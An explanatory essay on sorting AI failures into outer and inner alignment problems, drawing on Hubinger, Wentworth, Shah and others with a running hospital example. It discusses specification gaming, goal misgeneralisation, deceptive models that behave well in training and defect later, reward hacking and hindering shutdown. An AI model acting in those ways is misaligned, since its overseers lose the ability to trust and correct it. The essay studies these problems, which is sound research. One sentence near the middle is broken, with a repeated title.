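# Sorting data-driven AI failures into outer and inner alignment problems

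## Targets, training data and the outer–inner distinction

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Outer alignment means that the objective used to train a system matches the designers' intention, and inner alignment means that the trained system actually pursues that objective. Researchers use these terms, which date from 2019, to sort failures. A failure is an outer alignment problem if the system scores well on a badly chosen objective, and an inner alignment problem if the objective was well chosen but the system learned to pursue something else.

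Many failures start in the training data, and these are harder to classify as outer or inner. A wrong label can count as a fault in the objective, since training pushes the system to agree with it, or equally as bad evidence about a correct objective. Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding such cases, and some doubt that the question is worth asking.

### How training fits a model

Developers of a machine-learning system choose a model and a learning algorithm rather than writing out the system's behaviour by hand. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the algorithm tunes until the model does well by some measure. In supervised learning, the measure compares the model's outputs with labels, which are answers for past cases, given by people or taken from records.

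Imagine a hospital whose staff want a model that selects patients for extra care. They have the records of 1,000 past patients, half of them in high need, and beside each record a label: 1 for a patient the model should select, 0 for one it should pass over. From a patient's record x the model f computes a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ measures how far that prediction lies from the label y. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

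L(f) = (1/1000) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x₁₀₀₀), y₁₀₀₀)]

If ℓ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, a model that disagrees with 50 of the 1,000 labels has an average loss of 0.05. In practice, developers prefer a penalty that changes smoothly, because the usual training algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss and makes those changes. After training, the staff fix the parameters and apply the model to new patients, for whom nobody has a label.

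Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions, plays many episodes of a video game, for example. The game returns a number, the reward, for what the agent does, and the algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its expected total reward. When no simple program can compute the reward, developers often collect human judgements of the agent's behaviour, train a second model (a reward model) to predict those judgements, and use its scores as the reward.

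### Target, objective, feedback and behaviour

Speaking loosely of a model's "goal" conflates four things. The intended target is what the designers want the system to do or predict, whether or not they have written it down. At the hospital, it is to select the patients in high need. The training objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. The feedback is the labels, ratings or rewards that the training examples actually received, here the 1,000 ones and zeros. The behaviour is what the trained model does, here the selections it makes among old and new patients.

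Feedback can reward the wrong behaviour even when the designers' intention is sound. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using human feedback. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the evaluator rewarded this because it looked like a grasp on screen.

The hospital's formula shows why such cases are hard to sort. L(f) compares predictions with labels and contains nothing about where the labels came from, so a clerk who copies the labels from the wrong column changes the y's but not the formula. The clerk has changed the training objective if that phrase means the formula with its labels filled in, but not if it means the formula alone. Authors differ on which meaning they use, and this causes much of their disagreement about particular failures.

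Feedback also does not fully determine behaviour. Two rules that agree on all 1,000 patients have the same loss, even if they disagree on patient 1,001. Which rule training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well.

### The split of 2016 and the boat that circled

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorted machine-learning accidents by the stage at which things went wrong, three years before the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment came into use. It illustrated the stages with a fictional office-cleaning robot. First, the designers may write down the wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Second, the designers may know the right objective,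 or at least be able to ask a human about a given case, but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but it can't ask the owners about every item. Third, the system may fail even with a correct objective, because it learned from "insufficient or poorly curated training data" or because the model is too limited to express the right behaviour. For example, behaviour learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

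This scheme therefore classifies failures caused by poor data as cases where the objective is correct. An objective counts as wrong if harm would persist with perfect learning and infinite data. This test is useful, but it does not specify where the infinite data would come from, and more labels from a faulty source would only repeat the fault.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a clear case of a wrong objective in a real agent, which the company trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game does not directly reward progress round the course, but gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated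 lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, hitting them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

The learning algorithm worked in this case. The game awarded points as its rules prescribe, and circling earned more of them than completing the course normally could, so there was no reason to expect a stronger learning algorithm to steer the boat back to the race. The failure also did not depend on unfamiliar conditions, since the boat circled in the same game on which OpenAI had trained it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the misspecified reward rather than the algorithm, because the points for targets had changed which behaviour was optimal. They call this pattern specification gaming, which means scoring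 well on the training objective in a way the designers did not want. In the later vocabulary it is an outer alignment failure, and one of the least controversial examples in the literature.

### The definitions of 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the outer–inner distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to address a narrower worry about what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. By an optimiser they mean a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone do not make something an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching.

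"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the training objective, by which that algorithm selects models, the base objective. A trained model that runs a search of its own is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above), and the criterion in that search is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimiser found that did well in the training environment. The paper compares this with evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness and so produced human brains with aims of their own, sometimes including having no children. It offers the analogy mainly to explain the concepts and cautions that it is unlikely to survive close scrutiny.

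The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. After training, a mesa-optimiser's actions depend on its mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective, so both gaps affect its final behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A different objective, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, gives the same reward on those mazes. When the agent later encounters blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may reliably go to the doors, in which case they call it robustly aligned, or just as reliably to the red objects, in which case they call it pseudo-aligned.

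Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained on the podcast AXRP why the phrase "just as reliably" matters, using the example of an agent trained on mazes with a green arrow at the exit. The agent is then put in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If it gets lost, it has failed through lack of ability, but if it expertly navigates to the arrow, it has kept its ability and lost the intended objective, which is the failure he worries about. Agents that seek the arrow can't be told apart from agents that seek the exit by their behavior in training, so he looks to the inductive biases of the training process to explain which kind it produces.

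Taken strictly, the 2019 definition of inner alignment does not cover ordinary classifiers. Hubinger and colleagues note that neural networks for classifying images are not, in general, optimisers, and the hospital's model, which turns a record into a yes or a no, is very probably not one either. A model that is not an optimiser has no mesa-objective to align with the training objective, so calling a misbehaving classifier inner misaligned uses the term more widely than they did. They also described their work as "still only speculative" and allowed that mesa-optimisers might turn out to be very unlikely, in which case inner alignment would not be a concern.

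### The split in current use

The wider sense has become common. BlueDot, which runs a course on AI alignment, teaches that the human has a true goal X and translates it into a proxy goal X′ for training, and that the system then behaves as if it had a goal X″. Outer misalignment means that X′ differs from X, and inner misalignment means that X″ differs from X′. BlueDot infers X″ from the system's choices, so the system need not run any internal search. This scheme is easy to remember, but it has no separate term for the feedback, which must be either included in X′ or left out. BlueDot acknowledges that some failures are hard to classify and that researchers classify them differently. Hubinger now uses the terms loosely too. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment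 as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalise in misaligned ways.

BlueDot equates inner misalignment with goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for cases where a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. This can occur even when the designers' specification is correct, and the paper contrasts it with specification gaming, where the specification is flawed.

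Google DeepMind built its safety strategy on the same contrast. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) name specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two possible sources of misalignment in AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with broad human-level ability or more). They define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent, but they use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harm whose reason lies in the system or its training process, including statistical bias. Specification gaming occurs when the specification is flawed, and they explicitly state that the flaw may be in the reward function or the training data. Goal misgeneralisation can occur when the specification allows several goals that match on the training data but differ elsewhere.

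In 2016, Amodei and colleagues classed failures caused by poorly curated data as ones that can occur even with a correct objective. Shah and colleagues instead treat data that reward the wrong behaviour as a flawed specification, so the only data failures they still class under a correct one are those caused by insufficient data.

Shah and colleagues also divide the causes of bad behaviour into incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition in the model, but concede that the two may not be clearly separable. Their examples support this. In one hypothetical case, developers reward a coding system whenever one of its changes goes into use, even if the change has subtle faults, and the system comes to aim at getting changes into use instead of writing good code. They list the reward as an incorrect input and the resulting goal as flawed cognition. Another example is a decision system that rejects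 loan applicants from minority groups. Here they list only flawed cognition, a part of the model that responds to the applicant's protected status, although prejudiced decisions in the training data could produce such a part.

Other recent work keeps the pair and draws the line a little differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)

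According to one text, goal misspecification (a faulty goal given to the system) often results from underspecification, while goal misgeneralisation results from training on limited data. Shah and colleagues, writing two months later, instead connect underspecification with goal misgeneralisation. The term may refer to an incomplete statement of the goal in the earlier text and an incomplete set of training cases in the later one, but a reader who used it to sort failures would label them goal misspecification under the first and goal misgeneralisation under the second. The earlier text adds that both failures can occur in one system.

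The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise attributes misalignment to goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. For misgeneralisation, it cites an agent that kept going to a coin's usual place after researchers had moved the coin.

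### Three versions of the hospital

Throughout the example, the staff of the hypothetical hospital want extra care to go to patients in high need, and the model fails to achieve this in three different ways.

- The labels are biased: they record what the hospital spent on each patient in the past instead of what the patient needed.
- The labels are right, but the data contain a spurious feature, a scanner mark that goes with the high-need label among the 1,000 patients and has no stable connection with need.
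- The labels are right, but a distribution shift follows, because the model is then put to work at a children's hospital, on cases unlike those in its training data.

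## Judging the objective apart from the data

One way to classify the hospital's three failures is to judge the training objective alone, without the 1,000 records. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues judged objectives by asking whether harm would persist with perfect learning and infinite data. Evan Hubinger built a definition on the same idea in 2020 and defended it in the comments on *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), a post by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who counts the training environment as part of the objective.

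### Perfect training and infinite data

Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. He defines intent alignment using an agent's behavioural objective, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. The agent is intent aligned if, were it to pursue that goal without mistakes, it would do nothing that humans would judge bad or dangerous. An agent that makes mistakes in practice can therefore still be intent aligned.

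Perfect training rules out models that score badly because the algorithm stopped early or got stuck. Infinite data rules out models that do well on the cases they saw but badly on others. Adam Shimi, who summarised Hubinger's view in the discussion after talking to him, explained that "infinite data" includes all data from both the training environment and the deployment environment (the setting in which people use the model), so every possible input appears during training. Nobody could collect such data. But if the model has seen every case, the learner's inductive bias can't affect its behaviour, and any bad behaviour that remains must be what the objective scores highest.

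The boat in CoastRunners fails this test because circling the lagoon would still earn the most points after unlimited play. A model trained to maximise paperclips, Hubinger's example of an outer alignment failure, also fails.

A commenter on Wentworth's post showed with an example why the definition of outer alignment must cover more than the training cases. Suppose a reward function gives +100 for stepping on lava, but the training environment contains no lava. If outer alignment covered only the training cases, this reward function would count as outer aligned. An agent that later walked into lava at every chance would also count as inner aligned, since it does what the reward function favours. With infinite data, lava would appear and the reward function would no longer count as outer aligned.

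Hubinger always classes deception, where a model behaves well in training in order to misbehave later, as an inner failure. A deceptive model must eventually defect on some input, and infinite data would include that input, so the model would not be optimal. Another commenter objected that a model could return the correct output on every input and still do harm, for example by hacking the computer while it works out the answer. Hubinger replied that the model's output can be defined to include such effects. He argues similarly in *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, where he calls it an outer failure if a model exploits a security hole to raise its own reward, reasoning that the ways of hacking a loss function are part of its specification. These replies preserve the definition, but they expand "the objective" from a formula to the formula plus the machinery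 that computes it.

Outer alignment is only one of the conditions for a good result. Hubinger arranges them in a chain:

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → alignment

An agent has objective robustness if pursuing its behavioural objective without mistakes would lead to results that are acceptable under the training objective. So if the training objective captures what people want and the agent has objective robustness, the agent is trying to do what people want. It may still fail for lack of skill. Capability robustness means that the agent performs well on its own behavioural objective even in conditions unlike training. If the agent has this too, it takes no actions that people would judge bad. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since an agent can also turn out well by luck.

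In this chain, inner alignment matters only for objective robustness. If the model is a mesa-optimiser, inner alignment (a match between its mesa-objective and the training objective) is enough for objective robustness. A model that runs no internal search can have objective robustness without inner alignment.

### A maze with red exits

Shimi illustrated the rule with a variant of the door-and-colour maze from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The task is to reach the exit of a maze. Every exit in the training mazes is red, but exits elsewhere have other colours. A reward of 1 for reaching a red object is an outer failure, because it would not favour leaving a maze with a blue exit. A reward of 1 for reaching the exit is outer aligned, but the agent may still learn to go to red objects, which Shimi calls an inner failure.

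If the exits are the only red things in the training mazes, both designers' agents receive the same rewards. The same learning algorithm could produce the same red-seeking agent for both designers, and it would fail in the same way in a maze with a blue exit. The two failures are still classified differently, because the classification depends on the reward each designer's function would have given in mazes that were not used in training. An investigator with only the agent and its training log could not classify the failure without also having the reward function.

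For Shimi, the point of the distinction is to decide whether to change the objective or the data. The first designer should rewrite the reward, and the second should add mazes with blue exits. He admitted a weakness in this approach. Suitable data may be hard to find, and it may be easier to fix an inner failure by replacing a good objective with another good one from which training reaches the right behaviour.

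Shimi also thought it unrealistic to require every optimal policy to be aligned, and was satisfied if some were. Hubinger's requirement that all of them be aligned is reasonable only because he assumes infinite data. On the red-exit mazes alone, the exit reward has at least two optimal policies, going to the exit and going to red things. The second is bad, but it is no longer optimal once mazes with blue exits are included.

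### The rule at the hospital

Unlimited data would not help when the labels record past spending. If the billing office supplied a label for every possible patient, an optimal model would reproduce those labels and pass over high-need patients on whom the hospital spends little. The objective is therefore not outer aligned. This conclusion assumes that labeling by the billing office is part of the objective. Someone who described the objective as "predict need" and treated the spending labels as errors in the records would reach the opposite conclusion from the same definition of outer alignment.

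The scanner mark gives a different result. Among the 1,000 patients, a model that selects everyone with the mark may match every label. Infinite data would include a patient who has the mark but isn't in high need, and another who is in high need but lacks the mark. Because the labels are right, the model would get both patients wrong and no longer be optimal. The objective therefore passes the test, and the failure comes from what the model learned.

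The objective also passes at the children's hospital, as long as "high need" has a settled meaning for children. Infinite data would include every child the model will assess, each with the correct label, and an optimal model would select the right children. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a reply to an earlier version of Hubinger's definition, argues that many prediction tasks pass the test in this way.

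### Failures that are neither outer nor inner

The scanner and children's-hospital failures are not outer alignment problems, and under the 2019 definition they are not inner ones either, since the hospital's model is very probably not a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger accepted this consequence and wrote that outer and inner alignment do not cover the full space of alignment problems.

Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussion, described the resulting scheme in terms of behaviour. Bad behaviour is an outer problem if the training reward, or a natural extension of it, would have scored it highly. It is an inner problem if the agent is a mesa-optimiser and chose the behaviour to further its goals. If neither holds, Ngo called it "just a robustness problem, not an alignment problem". Two of the three hospital failures are robustness problems in this sense, as are most failures that poor data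 causes in ordinary classifiers.

Hubinger also offered a broad sense, in which inner alignment means that the trained model behaves well according to the training objective. This sense covers the cases of the scanner mark and the children's hospital, and it requires no claim about what happens inside the model. Ngo objected that it covers too much, because a model that fails only because it is too weak for the task would count as inner misaligned, and the term would no longer be about alignment. Hubinger said that in hindsight the 2019 paper should have kept "inner alignment" for the broad sense and used something like "mesa-alignment" for the narrow one. His later usage in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is close to the broad sense.

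Ngo's objection is a good one, but the narrow sense can be hard to apply in practice. An investigator must find out whether a network searches internally for ways to meet an objective, and the network's outputs alone may not show this. The broad sense can be applied to any model whose objective is known, but the investigator must then distinguish a model that has learned the wrong thing from one that has not learned enough.

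### Losing the ability or losing the goal

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had already described such a distinction in *2-D Robustness* (2019). Robustness is how well a system keeps working in conditions unlike its training. Mikulik splits it into robustness of capabilities and robustness of the objective, whereas people usually treat it as one quantity. Hubinger's agent that gets lost in a larger maze lacks robust capabilities, while the one that expertly reaches the green arrow lacks a robust objective. Both score badly on the training objective, but Mikulik considers the loss of the objective more dangerous in general, because a capable agent with the wrong goal might, for instance, hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, since people might prefer that some systems be totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue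 the wrong goal.

Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first explicit demonstrations of the dangerous kind of failure, in which agents trained by reinforcement learning kept their abilities outside the training conditions but pursued the wrong objective. Watching how an agent moves through a world helps an observer recognise this failure, because a skilful route to the wrong place looks different from stumbling about.

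Classifiers give much less evidence of their objective. Commenters on Mikulik's note disagreed about an image classifier that fails to recognise a panda. One called this a pure capability failure because the system has no mesa-optimiser. Another asked why it is not an objective failure, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. A third pointed out that the training loss rewards the use of fragile features that happen to predict the label, which makes the case look more like a flaw in the objective. The hospital's scanner failure divides opinion in the same way. The model can be described as poor at finding patients in high need or as excellent at finding patients with a mark, and it selects the same patients under both descriptions.

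Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour has to assume something about the agent's skill, because a clumsy agent with an ordinary goal can act identically to a skilled agent with an odd one. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure his two axes. The third commenter answered that people usually have evidence beyond behaviour and can run experiments. For example, if a little more training or a change of instructions makes the failure disappear, that is evidence about whether the model lacked the ability. The same commenter described a clear capability failure, in which a robot plans by searching for high-reward movements. Its planner uses the right reward, but the robot does badly in a new setting because the search is too hard.

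### Failures that pursue no consistent goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tried to measure how much of the error of language models could come from pursuit of a wrong goal. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

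On the coding tasks, for example, a result is 1 if the model's code passes a given unit test and 0 if it does not. Suppose the code passes in 27 of 30 runs. The average result is 0.9, so bias² is 0.1² = 0.01, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the incoherence is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. If the code fails in all 30 runs, bias² is 1, and the variance and incoherence are both 0.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on 500 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and on questions about safety-relevant behaviour such as accepting shutdown. They collected at least 30 answers for each question. For each multiple-choice question, they sampled 3 answers with each of 10 random sets of worked examples in the prompt.

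Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every kind of task. This could be partly because models reason longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent.

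Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

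They also trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function of four variables. They describe this as building a mesa-optimiser on purpose. Each network then produced 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The authors conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they gained the capability to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

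These results support the view that many failures belong in neither the outer nor the inner category. A model that gives a different wrong answer on each attempt is hard to describe as pursuing a wrong goal, whether from a bad objective or from bad generalisation. But low variance is much weaker evidence that a model has a wrong goal. A model that can never solve a problem may fail its test in all 30 runs, which is pure bias under the formula. The hospital's classifier returns the same answer whenever it receives the same record, so all its errors would be bias too, including errors at the children's hospital that come simply from a lack of knowledge about children.

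Hägele and colleagues divide the bias further into the sum of two terms: the deviation of average behaviour from the training objective, and the deviation of the training objective from the intended one. These correspond to inner and outer misalignment in the broad sense. They did not measure the two terms separately. They believed that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, and expected that with a badly specified objective the outer term would come to dominate as models improved. Their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits its use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. The models they tested were at the frontier in the summer of 2025 but no longer are.

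### Three objections to infinite data

Ngo raised the problem of memorisation. A model receives only finitely many inputs, so a table listing the correct answer to each would be optimal. Such a table does not seem to be trying to do anything, let alone what its designers want. If the table is not intent aligned, no objective is outer aligned, since every objective has an optimal table.

Hubinger answered that he requires good answers only on the inputs a model actually receives, in training or in use, and not on every input it could conceivably meet. On this reading the table is odd but harmless, because a table with the right answer for every patient who will ever enter the hospital selects the right patients and never receives anyone else as input. The reply addresses the consequences of memorising better than it addresses intent, because it is unclear what goal an observer should attribute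 to a table.

Wentworth objected that even if the data include every case from training and deployment, someone still has to decide how often each occurs. Training cases could make up 25 per cent of the pool or 98 per cent, or their share could approach 100 per cent as the pool grows. A system that maximises an average gives up performance on rare cases to gain it on common ones, so different mixtures have different optimal policies.

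Hubinger replied that this does not matter in supervised learning, since a model must get every data point right, however rare, to achieve a perfect loss. He agreed that it does matter in reinforcement learning, and specified that the optimal policy is the one that is best in the environment the model will actually encounter.

Wentworth then objected that the reply about supervised learning assumes identical inputs always carry identical labels. Suppose a system learns to predict cancer from MRI scans. In a finite data set, the same image probably never occurs twice, so a model can match every label. In infinite data, images do repeat, and not always with the same label, because a scan does not contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. No model can then be right on every data point. The best it can do is give the more frequent label for each image, so the best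 model again depends on how often each label occurs.

In an invented example, 60 per cent of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data, but only 40 per cent do at the clinic where the model will be used. The image is equally common in both places. If 98 per cent of the pool comes from training, the cancer rate for this image is 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × 40 = 59.6 per cent, and a model that minimises mistakes predicts cancer. If only 25 per cent comes from training, the rate is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45 per cent, and the model predicts no cancer. Every label is correct and every image appears in the data, yet in the first case the optimal model is wrong about most of the clinic's patients with that image. Under Hubinger's definition, this failure would be attributed to the objective, although it comes from a difference between the training data and the clinic.

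The same can happen at the children's hospital. If the records leave out age, a resting pulse of 130 may belong to an adult in danger or to a healthy baby, and the right answer depends on how many of each the model will see. Wentworth added that the problem isn't limited to identical inputs, because real learners treat many different inputs as the same.

Hubinger responded that he wanted the definition to remove generalisation from the question, so it was right to imagine a world in which generalisation causes no trouble. Wentworth agreed with the aim but answered that a definition should separate generalisation errors from faults in the objective when both occur, which a definition that works only when generalisation is not a problem fails to do. Wentworth has the better argument on this point, because few real records fully determine their labels.

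He still called Hubinger's overall decomposition sensible, and he suggested a repair, which was to judge the optimal models on the same mix of cases as in deployment. With the invented figures, the optimal model would then answer "no cancer", and the objective would count as outer aligned. Hubinger's answer for reinforcement learning already does this. But under this repair, nobody can tell whether an objective is outer aligned without also knowing where and on whom the model will be used.

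## Counting the training data as part of the target

Wentworth's definition of outer alignment includes the training data. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, he considers systems that finish training before deployment. Training can only reward what happens during training, so it optimises performance in the training environment. For Wentworth, outer alignment means that this performance is a good proxy for performance in deployment.

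### Expected reward in training

He sets out the argument for reinforcement learning. A policy π is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions, and the optimal policy π* is the one with the highest expected reward:

π* = argmax_π E_train[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

The rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂ and so on, and "argmax" picks the policy that maximizes the expression after it. E_train is an average over the situations in the training environment, weighted by how often they occur. Changing those situations can change π* even if the reward function stays the same, so the data help define the target. The hospital's loss L(f) is likewise an average over 1,000 particular records. Hubinger, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), avoids this dependence by taking the optimum over infinite data.

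Shimi's example of two maze designers supports Wentworth's choice. Their agents received identical rewards in training, yet Shimi classed one failure as outer and the other as inner. Under Wentworth's definition both are outer, because going to red objects earned full reward in both training runs. Neither agent ever received a reward in a maze with a blue exit, so the rewards specified for such mazes can't have influenced what either agent learned.

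Wentworth counts it as an outer failure if even one system that performs well in training would perform poorly in use, whether or not that system runs a search of its own. His simplest case is a virus that evolved to spread among the rodents of one Pacific island and spreads poorly on the mainland. The virus does no optimising, so it has no mesa-objective. It fails because fitness on the island was a poor proxy for fitness elsewhere.

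### The two-case argument

Suppose that training produces a policy with a malicious mesa-optimiser inside it, and that the policy acts against its developers' goals once in use. Wentworth distinguishes two cases:

- The policy earns the highest possible expected reward in training. Then at least one optimal policy is unaligned, and outer alignment has failed.
- The policy earns less than that. Then a better-scoring policy existed, and the training algorithm failed to find it.

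If outer alignment holds, the first case can't occur, so every remaining failure requires imperfect optimisation. The argument doesn't rely on a mesa-optimiser, so it applies equally to a classifier that does no searching. It also applies to deception. Wentworth calls a deceptive model's failure outer if the model achieves the maximum score in training, whereas Hubinger always calls it inner.

The argument is valid but less useful for assigning blame. Practically every trained model falls a little short of the best possible score. If the best-scoring behaviour is also bad, a strict reading still puts the model in the second case, even though better optimisation would not have helped. In the comments, Wentworth used a looser test: whether the bad behaviour received a high training reward. This test gives sensible results for near-optimal models but leaves "high" undefined.

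### Birth control and masturbation

Wentworth's main illustration treats evolution as a training process that selected humans for reproductive fitness in their ancestral environment. Wanting birth control pills did not reduce fitness there, because no pills existed. Even a human perfectly optimised for that environment might therefore use them today. Wentworth calls birth control an outer failure, because being fit in the ancestral environment no longer means being fit in the modern one.

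Masturbation was available throughout human evolution. Wentworth presumes that it wasted a little reproductive effort, but too little for evolution to remove it quickly, and that a more fully optimised human probably wouldn't do it. He therefore calls it a true inner alignment failure. Both behaviours plausibly come from the same desires, so his labels describe the history of selection rather than the person's psychology.

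The second label also depends on an uncertain fact. One commenter, who admitted to guessing, suggested that masturbation might have improved fitness by clearing out old sperm cells, or might have had health benefits when sex wasn't an option. If so, it didn't depart from the ancestral optimum, and the example fails. To apply the definition, we need to know whether a behaviour lowered the score in training, which is hard to establish for evolution but often easy for a model with a recorded loss.

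### What remains for inner alignment

On this account, inner alignment is about flaws in the search. Gradient descent does not check every possible setting of the parameters and keep the best, so a mesa-optimiser could in principle exploit weaknesses in the search and survive with a lower score. Wentworth compares this with gene variants that make their own inheritance more likely. In sexual reproduction, chance normally decides which of a parent's gene variants a child inherits, but these variants are passed on more often and can persist even though they somewhat reduce the organism's fitness. He considers the inner problem conceptually easy, since full optimisation would solve it, but potentially hard in practice, because that is computationally infeasible.

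In *Confucianism in AI Alignment* (2020), Wentworth argues that getting rid of mesa-optimisers would leave most of the problem in place. He imagines a company that chooses managers by their results in tests, which candidates learn to game. Even if every candidate became honest, some would have habits that happen to suit the loopholes in the tests, and the company would still promote them ahead of better managers. Likewise, if training gives a high score to a mesa-optimiser that exploits a loophole, it gives the same score to a model that behaves identically by accident.

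Wentworth still sees reasons to study mesa-optimisers. An imperfect search reaches some regions of the parameter space more easily than others, so it matters how much of the space leads to each kind of bad behaviour. He suggests that malicious optimisers might occupy more of the space than accidental bad behaviour does, or might do more harm on average, but notes that nobody yet knew how to measure how much of it they occupy.

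### The three hospital failures

When the labels record past spending, a model that reproduces them is optimal in training but passes over patients in high need. This is an outer failure, as it was under Hubinger's definition, but it no longer matters whether someone describes the objective as "predict need" or "predict the billing office's label", because the labels are part of the data and the data are part of the target. By the same reasoning, the clerk who copied labels from the wrong column did change the objective.

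The scanner-mark failure becomes an outer alignment problem if the mark matches the label for all 1,000 patients. Selecting everyone with the mark then gives zero loss, so an optimal model can fail on new patients. If a few records break the pattern and the model still relies on the mark, the search failed to find an optimal model, which is an inner alignment problem.

The children's hospital case is like the case of the virus on the mainland. The training records contain only adults, so a model can match every label and still make poor decisions about children. Wentworth's definition therefore classifies all three failures as outer, although the labels are wrong in only one of them.

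### Ngo's objection

Ngo objected that the definition makes almost every failure an outer one. Training environments are never identical to the world where people use a system, and developers can't simulate every dangerous behaviour in advance, so any error that first appears in use counts as outer. He thought that even an error seen in training could count, since if the optimiser didn't remove it, one can say that the data contained too few examples of it. He also said that in almost all plausible threat scenarios an AI system gains access to capabilities it lacked in training, so these scenarios resemble birth control rather than masturbation.

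He also argued that the definition departs from common usage. He quoted Hubinger, Mikulik and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, each describing models that do well on the training distribution but pursue something else in new situations. Researchers had wanted the term "inner alignment" for this failure, but under Wentworth's definition it counts as an outer alignment failure.

Wentworth answered that outer alignment requires a training procedure, including the model's architecture, that can handle the kinds of distribution shift people care about, not identical environments. He cited causal structure learning, which tries to recover what causes what instead of relying on correlations. This answers the charge that his standard is impossible, but it adds the architecture to a target that already included the data. "Outer" then covers nearly everything in the training set-up except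 how well the search performs.

A commenter on *Confucianism in AI Alignment* showed why the architecture has to be considered too. Suppose developers train a self-driving car in a simulator so good that only an expert could spot the flaws, such as perfectly spherical water drops and snow that falls without turbulence. Cars and lamp posts look real enough for the intended behaviour to carry over to real roads. But a policy could drive well whenever the drops are spherical and crash otherwise. It would earn full reward in the simulator, and there are far too many such policies to rule out one at a time. Something in the design must therefore favour some policies over others independently of the data.

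Another commenter suggested taking an outer-aligned system and adding a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every input in use. A policy can then behave well on 0 and badly on 1, so the system becomes an outer failure even though the reward and the task haven't changed. Yet an ordinary learner is unlikely to use a digit that never varies in training. When a similar example came up under his other post, Wentworth agreed about ordinary learners but noted that a model able to work out that it was in training could use the digit.

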